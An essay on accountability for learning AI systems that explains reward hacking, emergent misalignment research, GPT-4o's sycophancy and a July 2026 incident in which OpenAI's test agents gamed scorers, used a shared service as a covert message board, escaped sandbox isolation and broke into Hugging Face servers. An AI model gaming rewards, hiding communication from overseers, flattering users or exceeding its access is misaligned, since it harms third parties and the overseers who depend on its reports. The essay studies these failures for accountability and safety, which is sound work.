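# Algorithmic responsibility: accountability for learning systems and design for unexpected uses

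## What do responsibility and accountability mean when a system learns?

Algorithmic responsibility is the question of who must answer for what a computer system does, and who must prevent, repair or pay for the harm it causes. The question is harder for a learning system, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its builders cannot list in advance everything it will do or everything others will use it for.

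Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, addressed both difficulties in a June 2016 essay for Slate. The essay, "The Partnership of the Future" (ASU News, *In the news*, 2016), proposed six principles for designing artificial intelligence, all quoted in Coppock's *Satya Nadella*. In the fifth, Nadella called for "algorithmic accountability so that humans can undo unintended harm". He added, "We must design these technologies for the expected and the unexpected." He also wanted devices that detect new threats and devise protections as they evolve (Gerd Leonhard, *Microsoft's CEO Explores How Humans and A.I. Can Solve Society's Challenges*, 2016). MIT Technology Review called his concerns "noble and rational" but said technology leaders should have raised them earlier, given how much algorithms already shaped daily life.

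Nadella's principle combines accountability with design for the unexpected. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the harm a system has done and put it right, while design for the unexpected requires engineers to prepare for events they cannot specify in advance. The two are linked because it is hard to blame a designer for an outcome that no designer could have prepared for, and designers have less reason to prepare for outcomes they will never have to answer for.

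### Senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and an argument about machines can switch between them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these meanings with a story about a reckless and incompetent captain whose ship sank. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) retells it, the word can refer to the cause of the sinking, the captain's incompetence, his duties or his liability.

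In a more ordinary accident, the brakes of a delivery van fail on a hill and the van hits a cyclist. A driver is at the wheel, a delivery company owns the van, and a garage services it.

| Term | Meaning | In the van accident |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring the outcome about | A corroded brake pipe, the slope and the driver's choice of route all contributed |
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a position | The company must keep its vans roadworthy, and the garage must inspect the brakes |
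| Blameworthiness | Being a fair target of blame for a wrong | A mechanic signed off the brakes without looking at them |
| Answerability | Owing an answer to people who may properly ask for reasons | The driver owes the cyclist an explanation, even if he did nothing wrong |
| Accountability | Having to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences | The company must show its service records to an authority that can suspend its licence |
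| Liability | A legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, with or without moral blame | Under some rules the company must pay for the injuries although it took every care |

An accident has many causes, and some of them, like the corroded pipe, cannot be blamed. The philosopher Nicole Vincent, whose classification Philosophical Disquisitions summarises, holds that duties justify singling out one cause. We single out the garage rather than the slope or the pipe because its job was to inspect the brakes.

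A dispute over Google's image search involved the same step. 9News' *Microsoft's Nadella says 'A.I. must guard against bias'* reported that Kabir Ali, a Virginia high-school student, got police mugshots when he searched for "three black teenagers" and smiling groups when he searched for "three white teenagers". Google replied that unpleasant portrayals of sensitive subjects online can affect its results, and that the results do not reflect its own opinions. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor of information studies at UCLA, asked: "If Google is not responsible for its algorithm, who is?" Google's reply was about causes, and even a true account of where the pictures came from does not settle Noble's question about roles.

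Answering for something also differs from being to blame for it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (*Philosophy Compass*, 2009) uses the example of a motorist who has driven into a parked car. The owner may demand an explanation, and may criticise him if he walks off with a shrug, but she has not yet blamed him by asking. Blame becomes fitting if he has no explanation or a poor one. In ordinary moral life, people have this duty to answer as soon as they cause harm, even by innocent accident.

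In criminal law, the prosecution must usually prove both the act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, before a defendant has to answer. Some British statutes require less. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, once the prosecution has shown that a shopkeeper sold unsafe food, she can avoid conviction only by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. She has to answer before anyone has proved her at fault. Strict liability is harsher. Under the Water Resources Act 1991, a person who causes polluting matter to enter controlled water is guilty even if he could not reasonably have known it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* treats such convictions as unjust because a conviction condemns the person. A rule that obliges a company to explain its learning system is much milder than one that makes it guilty however careful it was, and the company usually has the records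 needed to explain it.

Accountability adds somebody with power over the one who explains. The cyclist can ask the company why the brakes failed, but the licensing authority can ask and then take the vans off the road. Usage of the term varies. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) uses "moral accountability" for the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people, which is close to answerability in the table, and "public accountability" for the duty of public agents to explain themselves to a public forum. Its example of the everyday duty becoming hard to meet is a doctor who relies on an opaque system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The doctor may have done nothing blameworthy but still owes the patient an answer.

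### Looking back and looking forward

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which is fault for harm that has already happened, from prospective responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. The two can fall on different people. If a company's van crashes because its brakes failed, and the company hires a new fleet manager the next day, she bears no blame for the crash, but she must now check every other van. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call prospective responsibility "active responsibility" and worry about engineers or managers who attend only to a system's technical benefits and do not see that preventing harm is part of their job.

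Nadella's phrase about undoing harm does not fit perfectly under either responsibility or accountability, because repair comes after the harm but does not require a finding of fault. A developer that could not have foreseen a harm may still be the only party able to correct the system.

Some philosophers explain blame by its effect on future behaviour. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward in order to change behaviour. R. Jay Wallace objects that this leaves out the attitude central to blame, which is directed at the particular person who did wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, critics also object that the view can justify treating people as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. The criticism is strong against Schlick's account of blame but weaker against the use of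 incentives in general. Fining delivery companies for every brake failure might produce safer vans, and a legislature could defend the fine for that reason without claiming that each company had behaved badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give incentives some weight, arguing that the more easily designers and operators can avoid blame for wrong behaviour, the less reason they have to prevent it.

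### What blame requires

A person is usually a fair target of blame only if they are a moral agent, helped to cause the outcome, had control over what happened, and knew or should have known what they were doing. Published lists of these conditions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing lists a causal connection, knowledge and the freedom to choose. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* focuses mainly on control and knowledge, which it traces to Aristotle's remark that force and ignorance make conduct non-voluntary, and assumes that the person is a responsible agent.

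**Moral agency** is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A toddler who releases the van's handbrake causes the crash but lacks this ability. Susan Wolf tested this condition for responsibility with an invented character, JoJo, whom a sadistic dictator raises to be a tyrant like himself. JoJo does what he wants and endorses his own desires, but his upbringing has left him unable to see that torture is wrong. Wolf doubts that it is fair to hold him responsible. Other philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, reply that his cruelty is still his own and that he can be blamed for it.

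The van example already covers most of what **causation** means, but omissions count too. The garage contributed by failing to inspect the brakes.

**Control** can mean the ability to have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that blame does not require this ability. In his example, Jones decides by himself to do something, while Black stands ready to force the same decision on him if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example rules out every alternative. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded from it that control means guiding one's conduct by a process that responds to reasons. On either view, the driver who presses a pedal that does not work has no control at that moment, but the company had control a month earlier, when the service fell due. Philosophers call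 grounding responsibility in such an earlier decision "tracing".

**Knowledge** is the condition for responsibility that learning systems complicate most. If somebody flips a light switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect, she caused it, but blame seems out of place. The difficult cases lie between full awareness and innocent ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a blameworthy person must be aware that the act is wrong, or whether the capacity to become aware is enough. If a company left a manufacturer's warning letter about brakes unopened, few people would accept its ignorance as a defence.

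One defence against blame is a justification, which claims that the act was right in the circumstances, as when a driver steers into a parked car to avoid a child. Doing the same to avoid a snail would not be justified. Another defence is an excuse, which concedes that the act was not justified but denies fault, as when the brakes fail without warning although the owner maintained them conscientiously. A driver who owned the car and had skipped the checks would be just as helpless when the brakes failed, but could fairly be criticised for the neglect. In both defences, the driver accepts that he has something to answer for.

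Unlike an excuse, an exemption removes the person from the practice of blame altogether. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped the modern debate, had in mind young children and people whose condition shuts them out of ordinary relationships. Others take what he called an objective attitude to them, and think about how to manage, treat or train them. The toddler at the handbrake has an exemption. A driver who blacked out in an unforeseeable fit does not, because he is an ordinary moral agent. Strictly, he has no excuse either, because the collision was not something he did.

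### How a learning system gets its behaviour

Suppose the delivery company fits its vans with an automatic braking system that monitors the road through a camera. Roads contain too many different things for a programmer to write adequate braking rules by hand, based on size and distance, so the developer trains a neural network. The network is a long chain of calculations that turns a camera picture into an estimate of how likely it is that an obstacle lies ahead. The calculations contain a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random.

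Training sets the network's parameters. A program gives the network a picture that people have already labeled with the right answer, measures the error in the network's estimate, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would shrink that error. It then moves every parameter a small step in the better direction and repeats the process with more pictures. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error, without being given right answers. It tries actions, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely.

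Training produces a table of numbers, and none of them is a rule such as "brake for cyclists". Engineers chose the pictures, the measure of error and the design of the network, which is why Nadella accepted a share of responsibility when Quartz interviewed him in September 2016. If Microsoft's image recognition had a bias, because of missing data or the way its engineers had set up the network, he thought the company was accountable for it as it is for bugs, and he said it would retrain the system. But the engineers did not write the individual decisions and cannot read them off the numbers as they would read a rule. They keep a good deal of control, since they can test, retrain or withhold the system, but they lack detailed knowledge of what it will do.

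Some systems keep adjusting their parameters while in use. Nadella described a customer-service bot that passes a hard question to a human agent and then learns from how the agent handles it. After some months, such a bot is not quite the one its developer tested, and the people who supply the material it learns from help shape its behaviour. They may supply bad material on purpose. Nadella said he had learned of this danger from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose offensive tweets had forced the company to apologise that March. Worry about responsibility gaps, where a harm seems to call for blame but nobody can fairly be blamed, began with systems that learn in this way.

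In other systems the developer fixes the parameters at release. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind current chatbots, usually work this way. A conversation does not alter their parameters, but their behaviour still varies. Suppose the delivery company uses an assistant built on such a model to answer customers' messages. The company writes its standing instructions, lets it keep notes on earlier conversations, and connects it to the booking system so that it can cancel orders. Changing the instructions, the stored notes or the connected tools changes what the assistant does, even though the parameters stay the same. Many such assistants also choose their words partly at random, so two identical messages can get different replies.

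If a system's parameters are fixed, an investigator can go back to the same version and try to reproduce a fault. But the developer tested only some settings, and the fault may depend on an instruction that the delivery company wrote later. The company is the deployer, the party that puts the system into service, and the customer who types a request is the user. The developer, deployer and user each have some control over the result and some knowledge that the others lack.

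### Two ways of being unexpected

The braking system might mistake a reflection in a wet road for a wall and suddenly stop the van in traffic. This is unexpected behaviour, because the system did something its makers had not predicted while doing the job they built it for. It would be an unexpected use if drivers discovered that the system holds the van still on a slope when they park close to a wall, and started relying on it instead of the handbrake while they unload. The two can combine, since a system is more likely to behave unexpectedly in a job that nobody tested it for.

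In the Quartz interview, Nadella accepted accountability for a bias built into Microsoft's service, but he said of outside developers' uses of it, "We can't know all the use cases", and he did not want the company to censor them. He has a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing observes that people often use technologies in ways their designers did not foresee, and that a design sets conditions for action without determining it. But this division is also convenient for a company that sells a general-purpose service, and the argument for it is weaker than it seems, because a maker that cannot know every use still knows that some will be unplanned and can often guess what sort they will be.

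An owner can foresee a kind of failure without foreseeing each instance of it. Suppose tests show that a van's braking system misses one obstacle in ten thousand. If a fleet meets a million obstacles in a year, and the roads resemble the tests, its owner should expect about a hundred misses, though nobody can predict which obstacles they will be. Nadella advised using the system's own measures of confidence to detect such exceptions and hand them to a person. That suits a customer-service desk better than a braking van, where there is no time to ask. It also misses errors that the network makes with high confidence.

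Makers should foresee more as experience with a technology grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a 1990 case of Friedman's in which a programmer released a computer worm, code that copies itself, as an experiment on the early internet. He knew it would spread, but it spread much faster than he expected and got out of control. Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little anyone then knew about worms. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, the maker of a braking system can no longer claim that nobody knew image recognition made mistakes. It can claim that nobody could have predicted the miss that injured this cyclist, but whether that is a good excuse depends on the precautions it took against misses in general.

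## Why do learning systems surprise the people who build them?

How much a system's makers could have foreseen depends on how the failure arose. The score used in training may omit something they wanted, the training examples may fit more than one aim, or the world may differ from the examples. Training on one task can also change how the system handles others, and users' reactions can change the system itself. Systems that behave well alone may behave badly together.

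### A goal with something missing

Suppose a developer trains a program by trial and error to play a boat-racing game. She wants it to win races, but the training method can only maximize a number, so she uses the game's score. Each floating target is worth 10 points and reappears six seconds after the boat hits it. Crossing the finish line earns 500 points and ends the game, which otherwise stops after 300 seconds.

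| Strategy | Points from targets | Finishing bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the finish in 100 seconds, hitting 20 targets on the way | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Circle three neighbouring targets every six seconds until time runs out | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

Once the program has circled the three targets by accident, training reinforces those moves until it circles for the whole game. The developer could have prevented this with a finishing bonus of more than 1,300 points, but only if she had noticed the three targets and done the calculation.

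OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing program from about ten years earlier that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. Engineers call this reward hacking. OpenAI now sees more elaborate versions of it in its agents, language models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser.

In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs with its own. It found a weakness in the test set-up that gave it access to the original, and it submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced the method. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating had increased over the training runs it examined.

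OpenAI could not have listed that trick in advance, but it had known for a decade that systems exploit whatever a score leaves out. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. It also points out that people often want a capable agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to penalise during training. A scoring rule that penalised every unplanned method would also penalise the good ones.

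### A second goal that fits the training

A system can also learn the wrong thing from a score that omits nothing. Suppose the delivery company trains a small robot to carry parcels to the loading bay, and rewards it only when a parcel arrives there. In the training yard, the bay is always behind a yellow door. "Go to the loading bay" and "go to the yellow door" therefore earn the same reward on all 10,000 training runs, and nothing in the reward favours the rule the company intended. The company then moves the robot to a second yard, where the bay is behind a green door and the yellow door opens on to the street. If the robot has learned to go to the yellow door, it will still carry parcels efficiently, but it will take them to the street.

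The company needed a training yard in which the yellow door and the loading bay were in different places. Another 10,000 runs in the first yard would not have helped, and neither would a better reward. Engineers know that a limited set of examples fits more than one rule. It is hard to guess which other rule the system has learned, because yards differ in countless ways and most of those differences do not matter.

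OpenAI suspects something similar in its own agents. It trains some models to divide a job among several agents, which share information through a collaboration tool the company provides. The training rewards agents for using the tool to share information with others on the same job, but it would also reward a broader habit of sharing with any agent they can reach. These two habits lead to different behavior when agents lack the tool but can communicate another way. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents without the tool left notes for one another in shared storage. It believes the habit spread from training with the tool, but has not shown this by experiment. The notes also earned reward in some training runs, so a gap in the scoring may explain part of the habit.

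### Conditions that training did not cover

Unlike the robot, which learned the wrong job well, a system can learn the right job but do it badly in conditions that were rare or absent in training. Suppose the van's braking system misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and 100 in 1,000 in falling snow. If snow appears in 1% of the test pictures, the system misses about 2 obstacles in 1,000 overall, and the developer reports that figure. A company in a northern town then buys the system for a winter in which 40% of obstacles appear in snow. With the same parameters, the system will miss about 41 obstacles in 1,000, roughly twenty times the reported rate.

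The developer could have found this out by measuring performance in snow separately instead of publishing one average. It is harder to prepare for conditions missing from the tests, such as a new type of vehicle introduced after release. Even then, the developer knows that roads change and can record which conditions it tested.

With a language model, the conditions include its standing instructions and the software around it. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, instead of the bare set-up used for research, could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring for customers, but a developer who had tested the model only under product conditions would have had little warning of how it behaved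 in the laboratory. OpenAI's research tests also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the system around it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of a particular job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far beyond that job. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the effect, reports that the training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security weakness.

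Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this material, and it then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with what its developers intended, to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. One answer to a philosophical question was that humanity should be subservient to AI. These figures appear in the publisher's Japanese summary of the paper, Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*. Nature Asia's English release adds that the effect also occurred in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

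Wang and colleagues tested whether the cause was training on code or training on incorrect material. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers to them. Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers in any of the fields gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, while models fine-tuned on correct answers or correct code did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly incorrect answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously incorrect ones, so a company that only skims its training data could miss the more harmful errors.

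An ordinary safety test may miss the change. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no strong sign of the effect on a standard set of harmful requests.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. In most cases, stopping the fine-tuning after the model had learned the task but before its other behaviour changed avoided the effect and kept over 90% of the model's performance on the task. Wang and colleagues readily found broad misalignment with artificial bad advice, but with data written by people they found it only when the original model was already slightly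 misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. Part of the disagreement may come from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that a single misalignment rate depends on the questions, the judge that scores the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

The remedies are also less certain than they first seemed. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of the insecure code with 200 harmless examples. Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice, but then noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. A developer relying on their first result would have thought the model was repaired when it had mainly responded to answer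 length.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of similar patterns and found stories about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). On this account, the model had already learned from human writing how villains talk, and fine-tuning on bad answers made it more likely to talk that way.

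Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only told to act evil did not show this pattern. The researchers also found that removing the internal direction linked to insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice behave worse. These results are evidence against a single switch shared by all affected models, but they do not account for the experiments in which Wang and colleagues increased and decreased malicious answers.

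The correlation also affects what a maker can know in advance. Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which smooths out variation between individual answers, and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could help predict its behaviour afterwards. Somebody who already suspects misalignment can use such measurements to find where it is likely to appear. The measurements would not have alerted a company in 2024 that had no reason to think insecure code could affect a chatbot's opinions about humanity, but a company that fine-tunes a model today has a reason to check.

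### Feedback from users

Users can influence even a model whose parameters stay fixed between releases, because a developer may use their reactions to train the next version.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several signals into one rating for each answer. For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can either answer candidly or flatter him.

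| | Main signal | Users' clicks | Combined, clicks weighted 20% | Combined, clicks weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Flattering answer | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

Moving from the lower weight to the higher one makes training favour flattery over candour, although neither signal has changed and each is useful on its own.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar explanation, based on an early assessment. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's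 standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, since people who enjoy flattery will say they like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluations and user trial had gone well, a decision it later called wrong.

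OpenAI had less excuse for missing GPT-4o's flattery than for missing an obscure loophole in a game. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery, yet none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI did not know that this combination of changes would make the model too flattering. Afterwards it added tests for flattery and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when they are hard to quantify. It also planned an optional trial stage in which users could comment before launch.

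### Many agents together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI expected the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach a shared internal service they used to install software.

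On July 8 the agents began using that service as a message board, and some of them reached the internet through it. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran their own code on dozens of its servers, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

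METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of those 1,200 agents joined the attack.

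Reward hacking was part of the cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's technical report says the agents were trying to find solutions online, but METR, which read the messages and the agents' written reasoning, concludes that the agents were mainly looking for information about the automatic scorer. Many agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they had read a public paper on ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

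Because there were many agents and they could communicate, they behaved in ways that a test of one agent would not have revealed. They divided the work and passed on passwords and techniques that others had found. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the group information about the scorer. An agent could also drop its caution after a message from another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Others read the board and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

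OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, which suggests that nobody could have seen it coming. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the signs that the company had missed or had not acted on, and OpenAI's own chronology bears this out:

- **May 12:** During training, an agent left a note on the shared service asking others for a missing file.
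- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **July 4 and 5:** Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline and closed the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders handling the problem did not realise that the agents had been communicating.
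- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to connect the two events the next day.

OpenAI then blocked the test and, by July 25, stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It restricted network access from its research computers and now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training agents to stop and report when a task is impossible. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before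 the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying this incident, and the next incident may be different.

Outside checks on this account are limited. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and took no payment. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how the company handled the incident. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the explanation based on training with the collaboration tool.

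### Surprises of kind and surprises of instance

In most of these cases, the makers knew about the kind of failure but were surprised by the particular instance. Reward hacking had been familiar for a decade before an agent copied the hidden software library. Developers of image-recognition systems know that their systems may do worse in conditions that were rare in training. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery before they released the flattering model. The robot that learned to look for a yellow door is a similar case, but knowing that a system may have learned an unintended goal helps a developer much less than knowing that snow is difficult.

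Emergent misalignment was a surprise because it was a new kind of failure. Before 2025, a company that trained a model on poor programming examples could reasonably have expected it to write poor programs and nothing worse. After Betley and colleagues published their results, the same company could still be surprised by which questions drew malicious answers, but it could no longer say that nobody knew such training could produce them.

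The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because people inside OpenAI knew different things. Agents had built themselves a secret message board, which was a new kind of behaviour when the first note appeared in May. By July, some people at the company already knew about it. One team had seen the board in use more than five weeks before the outage, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know it existed.

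## How do designers look for behaviour they did not predict?

Designers can look for unexpected behaviour before there is a system to test, by working out on paper how it could do harm. Later they test the system, and after release they monitor it in use. How thoroughly they look affects how much they can be blamed for what they miss, because not knowing about a problem is a poor excuse when a well-known method would have revealed it.

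### Working backwards from harm

Failure mode and effects analysis is an older way of looking for hazards. Engineers ask how each part of a design can fail and trace the consequences. For the delivery van, they would note that a brake pipe can corrode, work out that the brakes would then lose pressure, and schedule an inspection. The method suits accidents that begin with a broken part, but it works less well for the van's automatic braking system. Engineers can list "misses an obstacle" as a failure of the neural network, but when the network misses a cyclist in snow, nothing in it has broken, and the same parameters would have detected her in sunshine.

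System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm that designers want to prevent. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system rather than from a chain of broken parts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every part of an AI system works properly. Suppose the van's braking system releases the brakes whenever the driver presses the accelerator, so that the driver can always override it. If the system brakes for a cyclist and the startled driver presses the accelerator by mistake, the van hits her even though the camera, network, brakes and override all worked as their designers intended.

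An STPA of the braking system would have four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The engineers list outcomes that nobody will accept, such as an injured cyclist, and the conditions that could lead to them. One such condition is a van moving too fast to stop before an obstacle. Another is a van that stops suddenly with a lorry close behind. Each hazard, turned round, becomes a requirement.
2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The computer controls the brakes and receives pictures from the camera. The driver can override the computer. The delivery company decides which vans go out in snow, and the developer sends out new versions of the software and should receive reports of failures.
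3. **Unsafe control actions.** They take each action in the diagram and check whether it could cause a hazard in any of four ways, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They ask why each unsafe action might happen, change the design, and go through the steps again.

The third step looks like this for two of the actions:

| How the action could be unsafe | The computer applies the brakes | The developer sends out a new version |
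|---|---|---|
| It does not happen | The van does not brake for a cyclist | The developer has a fix for snow, but the vans keep the old version |
| It happens and causes a hazard | The van brakes for a reflection with a lorry close behind | The new version handles snow but misses cyclists at dusk |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The van brakes too late to stop | The vans receive the new version before the tests are finished |
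| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The computer releases the brakes while the van is still moving | A trial version stays on the vans after the trial ends |

In the fourth step, the engineers might ask why the developer would fail to fix a fault that occurs in snow. One possible answer is that drivers report near misses to the delivery company, but nobody there passes the reports on to the developer. Fixing this requires a reporting line, which work on the network cannot replace.

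Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied the method to a chatbot that recommends walking trails. With a language model's help, they listed 20 groups of people the chatbot could affect, 145 losses those people might suffer, and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Identifying hazards from the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The chatbot might, for example, send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas or out in dangerous conditions, a hazard they say they would not otherwise have thought of. They then designed safeguards against three of the hazards and checked the safeguards too. Their first plan for monitoring the chatbot relied on a dashboard, but nothing ensured that an operator would look at it regularly, or keep looking after receiving too many notifications.

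The example supports their claim that developers could have anticipated many "unintended consequences". It does not show how many, because they did not compare the list with harms that later occurred, and even a list of 1,159 hazards can omit an important one. STPA is probably most useful for finding gaps in supervision. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff followed up a security alert but let the test continue. An analyst listing the ways staff could fail to stop a test would have had to consider that case, even without knowing what the agents would do next.

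### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Car makers have a standard for systems that are dangerous without being broken. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as its makers built it but copes badly with its surroundings. Its subject is "the safety of the intended functionality", and it sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to dangerous behaviour. For the van, the four groups might contain these situations:

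| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A cyclist crosses in daylight | An obstacle lies ahead in falling snow, where tests have shown many misses |
| **Unknown** | A new model of scooter appears, and the network happens to recognise it | A wet road reflects a shop sign in a way that the network takes for a wall |

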